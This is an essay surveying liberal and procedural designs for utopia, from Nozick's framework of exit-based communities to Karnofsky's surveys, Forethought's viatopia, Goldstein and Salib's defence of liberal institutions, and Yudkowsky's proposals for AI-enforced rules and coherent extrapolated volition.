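Maletopia's author told critics that anyone a tribe turned away could found their own group. Other writers base their whole design on this freedom. They would fix rules for living together and let people choose everything else, so nobody has to know in advance which kind of life is best.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick proposed the best-known design of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that also contains the experience machine. He asks readers to imagine that they can create any world they like, including its inhabitants. But the inhabitants can create worlds too, and will leave for any world they prefer. Nozick calls a world that people are free to leave an "association". A world that some inhabitants may not leave is an "east-berlin", as the study-guide publisher SuperSummary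 explains.

A world has to treat people at least as well as its rivals would, or they will leave, so someone who creates a world full of servants will soon be alone in it. Suppose a musician adds 10 units of enjoyment a day to the lives of others in whatever world she joins. If her present world gives her 4 in return, another can attract her by offering 6, and competition will raise the offer to nearly 10.

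Nobody can create worlds, so Nozick's practical proposal is a society of many communities that anyone may found or leave. A community can ban private property or require daily prayer, because its members have agreed to live that way. The state only protects people's rights. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, that means stopping communities from attacking each other and making sure dissatisfied members can leave.

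Nozick doubts that one kind of life would be best for everyone, because people differ so much. *What if AI development goes well*, a post on AI governance, quotes his long list of examples, which includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses, Henry Ford and the reader's parents. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that even if one pattern were ideal, Nozick thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could plan it, because human relationships are so complex. With many communities, people can try several ways of living and abandon the ones that fail.

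That is a good argument for having many communities, but a weaker one for having only a minimal state. Nozick thought the two were equivalent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* treats the framework as his utopian argument for the minimal state. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas disagrees. He thinks people could achieve this utopia outside a state but not within one, and that Nozick went wrong by rejecting anarchy at the start. A state strong enough to get people out of any community could also impose its own way of life on every community, but without a state, a powerful community could stop its members from leaving.

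### Stable rules in place of managed lives

If a superintelligent AI enforced the rules, it could also help people in many other ways. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky asks how much help would be good for them. He starts with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which had once seemed absurd to him because later judges know more. He later learned that courts follow precedent because people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what courts will do. Predictable laws let people improve their own lives, so the law doesn't have to make the world perfect.

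An AI could undermine this by helping too much. Suppose it wants someone to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that they will earn $999,750 by working, and gives them the remaining $250. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, their work made no difference to the total, even though they seem to have earned 99.975% of it themselves.

| What the AI does | Total if the person works | Total if they do nothing | Difference their work makes |
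|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops them up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives them $1,000,000 whatever they do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift costs far more than the $250 but interferes less. One reader pointed out that this depends on what the AI would have done if the person had worked less hard. Yudkowsky accepts the odd consequence that the same $250 gift can be better or worse for someone depending on how the AI decided to make it. He thinks people reasonably care about steering their own lives as well as about where they end up.

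Yudkowsky recommends helping people by giving the world better rules, which are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. If people lived with something like a god, they would pray to it for favours. They don't pray to gravity to keep an aeroplane in the air, because they know gravity works the same way every time, so engineers learn how it works and design wings. He offers such a world as a minimum that any alternative should match.

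A reader doubted that the rules could be both better and simple. The reader argued that the improvements people want concern complicated things, so applying the rules might take intelligence, and people would then be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict human judges, even though judging is complex, because judges think much as they do. He conceded that a mind smarter than humans would be harder to predict. He also thought that modern law fails his test because nobody can know all of it. One reader proposed a tax code about one page long, and another asked how it would define income.

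### Four laws and their loopholes

*A free Utopia*, a post prompted by Alicorn's objections to the laws of fun, reduces the rules to four. Nobody may physically harm others without their permission, damage their property without permission, restrict their freedom, or plot to do any of these things. Boxing and suicide would be legal. AI police step in only if someone breaks a law, is about to break one, or asks for help. An AI runs the economy and gives people whatever they ask for, unless it would take too many resources. Groups can set up sub-societies with extra laws on their own land, but the only punishment they can impose for breaking those laws is expulsion.

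According to the post, most other utopias could exist inside this one, and fun theory would be unnecessary because an AI would recommend things people will enjoy. But the AI would need to predict enjoyment, so the problem of measuring it remains. A mistake in the AI's advice would at least do less damage than a mistake in a law, because people could ignore the advice.

Alicorn repudiated any association with the post, and other readers asked whether it was satire. More usefully, one reader objected that the police have to decide what restricts freedom. Telling someone a fact can narrow the range of things they are likely to do, so the police might stop people from talking to each other. The same reader asked what would happen if human happiness needed a fifth law that the author had forgotten, since the post describes no way of adding one.

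Freedoms can also conflict. If one person drums all night and a neighbour can't sleep, nobody has damaged any property, and whether anyone has suffered physical harm is debatable. The police would restrict the drummer's freedom by stopping the drumming and the neighbour's by allowing it. They need to know which freedom matters more, but the four laws don't specify this.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

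Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopia, wrote some of his own and surveyed several hundred people about the most appealing ones. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports that none averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the highest-rated utopia, which resembled Nozick's framework, people may do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and technology has made everything affordable. A utopia centred on government scored very badly, although most respondents identified with the political left.

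In the winning description, everyone also felt happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships, which must have helped. But a version with no mention of happiness, wealth or fulfilment still came third, so freedom seems to have had some appeal of its own.

Karnofsky thinks utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, which people need for humour, friendship and adventure. They sound homogeneous because a writer describing daily life has to choose a particular life, and most readers would want a different one. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that no description includes. B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* offers a four-hour working day with plenty of time for chess and tennis. Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and half-hearted tennis, and felt worse when he learned that the community had made it taboo to thank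 anyone.

A writer can avoid these problems by promising only freedom, but then readers have little to picture. The survey also can't show whether people would dislike living in the utopias they rated. Karnofsky expects most people from a thousand years ago would find a description of today's world horrible, even though today's world is probably much better than theirs.

### From the status quo to pure pleasure

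Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, therefore describes a range of worlds and invites readers to find the point on it that suits them. From the most conservative to the most radical, they are:

- The present world without cancer, and then without other plainly bad things such as hunger.
- A world in which nobody has to work, but people compete to make art, games and discoveries. A "song" might be fifty simulated years of someone's life that end, just after a divorce, with the perfect tune in a bar. People still feel jealousy and disappointment.
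- The same world after meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer and kinder.
- A world in which everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time.

In his survey, single improvements were far more popular than whole worlds. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all averaged 4.5 or more. People can apparently agree on which problems to remove without agreeing on what kind of world they want, which favours the conservative end.

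Another option is a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. Citizens choose a door and a procedure for reconsidering. They might remember the waiting room and return whenever they like by silently reciting a pass code, or forget it and be returned to it after ten years. Anyone can design another world and add a door. Karnofsky finds this more satisfying than any of the four worlds alone.

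Forgetting would address Yudkowsky's worry that a visible shortcut spoils a game, since nobody could be tempted by an exit they didn't remember. But someone who becomes miserable in the second year can't leave until the tenth. Two people who fall in love behind the same door may also have different return dates without knowing it.

Karnofsky expects people to improve the world through many small decisions, not by choosing a utopia this way. He thinks a change that sounds terrible when everyone makes it at once can be welcome when some people make it gradually. For example, many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World*, but others can still be monogamous without much pressure to change.

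### What a happy and free world could still get wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a world of free and contented people could waste most of its potential. Their target is what they call easygoing liberalism, the view that material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. They intend their common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy and free people, to be just what an easygoing liberal wants, and then look for flaws that its inhabitants might not notice.

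If people own digital minds like software, the minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, even without suffering. If digital minds get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. If the first to arrive in space can claim whole star systems, a tiny number of people may end up owning nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share of space instead, much of it may go to people who waste it or use it for harm. The first generation able to make society's values permanent might also do so before thinking hard about them.

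Moorhouse and MacAskill note that it often wasn't obvious at the time, even to the victims, that slavery and the subjugation of women were wrong. They think factory farming may now cause enough suffering to offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Future people could also engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives, so their approval would be weak evidence that their lives were good.

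If a future's value is the product of separate factors, small flaws in each can greatly reduce it. With ten factors at 90% each, the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the maximum. Each factor would have to reach about 93% for the future to be mostly great, and about 99% for it to be a eutopia by Forethought's definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression, which can make their life much closer to an ordinary one than to an excellent one.

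But the product depends on how someone divides the factors. If health is one factor at 90%, it multiplies the total by 0.9. If physical and mental health are separate factors at 90% each, they multiply it by 0.81. Splitting ten factors into twenty this way would lower the result from 35% to 12%, although nothing in the world had changed. The model is a good warning that one flaw can spoil a future, but its percentages mean little until someone justifies the list of factors.

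#### The easygoing liberal's reply

An easygoing liberal can answer in Forethought's own terms. Anyone who wouldn't give up common-sense utopia for a 60% chance of eutopia already scores common-sense utopia as mostly great. A list of its possible flaws changes that score only if it changes their mind about the gamble. Moorhouse allows for a similar view in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, on which someone asks only that their own corner of the universe be as they want it and that the rest avoid anything morally repugnant. He adds that a future with a score near zero could still contain real joy, possibly far more than people have enjoyed so far.

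Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such views have trouble with very large civilisations. If one solar system of happy people achieves half of the greatest possible value, value must level off early. Suppose the disvalue of bad things levels off separately in the same way. In a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, one part in 10²² of misery is a solar system's worth, enough to cancel half of the possible value. Subtracting bad from good before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then a civilisation with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of joy and one common-sense utopia would count as mostly great.

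The second result is hard to accept. The first is less damaging because common-sense utopia is small and has very little suffering, so it keeps its high score. An easygoing liberal could conclude that expanding across the universe is risky unless people can prevent almost all suffering there.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend liberal institutions while setting a high standard for outcomes, since they want far more people and far richer ones. They argue that markets and democracy will do better on average than any alternative, even if these institutions achieve only 10% of what is possible. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, because they can remove a government when things are going badly. This addresses many of the hidden flaws better than a low standard for success does, since a designer could make the same mistakes and be harder to remove. It works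 less well when the victims can't vote, as with animals and digital minds.

### Procedures that postpone the answer

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) advises people to assume that they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. Instead of choosing one, he proposes aiming for "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as an intermediate stage where society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help.

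Forethought suggests that a viatopia might have abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and public debate in which better arguments win over time. It would also keep many possible futures open. Viatopia differs from both utopianism and protopianism. Utopianism aims at an ideal final state that later generations usually find appalling. Protopianism means solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no good way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can first become wiser.

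Even with this approach, people need some idea of a good future now, to tell whether society is on track for one. Goldstein and Salib raise a different problem with MacAskill's formal definition, which requires a viatopia to have an expected value of at least 50% of a best feasible future. Suppose a small group could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching that level and no value otherwise, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45%. The coup has an expected value of 10%, but it is the only route to a viatopia. On Forethought's scale, however, crossing the threshold adds no extra value, so a consistent viatopian should reject the coup.

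MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which a safe and stable humanity would debate what is good before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 350 times as large in two centuries. Preventing growth and change for that long would take severe restrictions. They can't see how a long reflection that allowed growth and change would differ from what liberal societies already do.

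Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", proposed in 2004, would leave it to an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his example, someone asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving them box B serves what they really want. The AI would do the same for humanity as a whole and act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, so the result might resemble a short list of prohibitions. He also hoped that people would have no reason to fight over who programmed the AI, since its programmers wouldn't be choosing its values.

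The programmers would still have to choose how to extrapolate people's wishes. A religious person might wish to have stronger faith and also to know more, and the result could depend on which wish the AI granted first. People's wishes might also never have much in common. And if the AI reached a conclusion that horrified everyone, someone would have to decide whether to obey it. Goldstein and Salib consider it illiberal to force people to obey, but suspect that an AI limited to arguing its case would persuade few people.

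### Whoever writes the specification

In 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people who specify the good choose goals that suit their own preferences. This was true of those who proposed maximising saved souls, a workers' paradise or total happiness. Edgeworth, who found that utilitarianism justified the privileges of men like himself, is a clear case. The contributor concludes that a lasting institution shouldn't depend on having found the correct ethics, but doesn't conclude that there isn't one.

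Asking people what they want is the obvious alternative, but their wants come partly from the institutions they already live under, and how they are asked distorts their answers. People who compare two AI responses, for instance, tend to prefer the longer and more confident one. Somebody then has to combine answers that disagree. The contributor complains that most research deals only with this last step, which is of little use if the answers are already misleading.

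The contributor would instead design a procedure and judge it by how little people regret its results decades later. Nobody can measure that regret in advance, so designers need a substitute measure. Because people may want very different things, the procedure should rule out only what designers are confident is bad and protect people's ability to pursue whatever goals they turn out to have. The contributor admits that the argument for settling so little is the least developed part of the proposal.

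The history is a reason for suspicion, but a goal can suit its author and still be right. The argument also applies to procedures. Nozick cared a great deal about liberty and designed a utopia based on it, and someone who wants institutions to protect people's capacities also has a view about what matters. Regret is a poor test if institutions shape what people want, because people who have stopped wanting what they can't have don't regret lacking it.

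### Leaving, growing up and dividing the universe

Freedom to leave protects people only if leaving is easy enough. Suppose a woman would gain 2 units of enjoyment a day by moving to another community, but would lose 1,000 units by giving up her friends and learning a new language. Her gains would make up for the loss after 500 days. If her community raises the loss to 10,000, perhaps by forbidding members to speak to anyone who has left, that would take nearly 14 years. She also needs somewhere to go. In Nozick's bidding, communities compete for people who contribute a lot, so someone who needs constant care might be free to leave but find no community willing to accept them.

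Children don't choose the community they are born into. Nozick recognised that someone has to make sure they learn about other ways of life, and that their community may not want them to. The most popular utopia in Karnofsky's survey lets parents choose their children's education, so parents would decide whether their children learn about these alternatives. In *A free Utopia*, the law against restricting freedom would stop parents from setting bedtimes if it covered children, but if it didn't, parents could keep a child in their sub-society for years. Any workable version needs an age at which children can leave and someone outside the family who can check on them before then.

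People who don't exist yet can't choose a community or bargain over the rules. Markets neglect them because today's investors mostly don't care about the distant future, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. They expect longer lives to help, since someone who plans to be alive in a thousand years has a selfish reason to look after the world. But such a person would still prefer investments whose benefits they could keep for themselves. Voting is also a problem if people can manufacture voters, because whoever could buy the most computing power could win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AIs' total share of votes or how fast they reproduce.

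The rules also need a starting division of resources. Goldstein and Salib would let people claim property in space, even on a first-come basis, and expect trade to move it to those who can use it best. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that trade might stop if each owner wants as much as possible, because one owner's gain would then be another's loss. Goldstein and Salib answer that inventions can make both owners better off. Suppose Ana owns 90 galaxies, Ben owns 10, and each galaxy yields one unit of value. Ben finds a way to double the yield and sells it to Ana for 20 galaxies. Ana's total rises from 90 to 140. Ben ends up with 60, compared with the 20 he would have if he used the invention without selling it.

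Both gain, but Ana still has more than twice as much as Ben because she started with more. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome from a suitable starting division, but the proof doesn't establish which outcome to choose. Goldstein and Salib would correct unfair results through taxes and elections. Voters dividing 100 units between Cara and Dan would still need to decide whether Cara should get 80, 50 or some other number.
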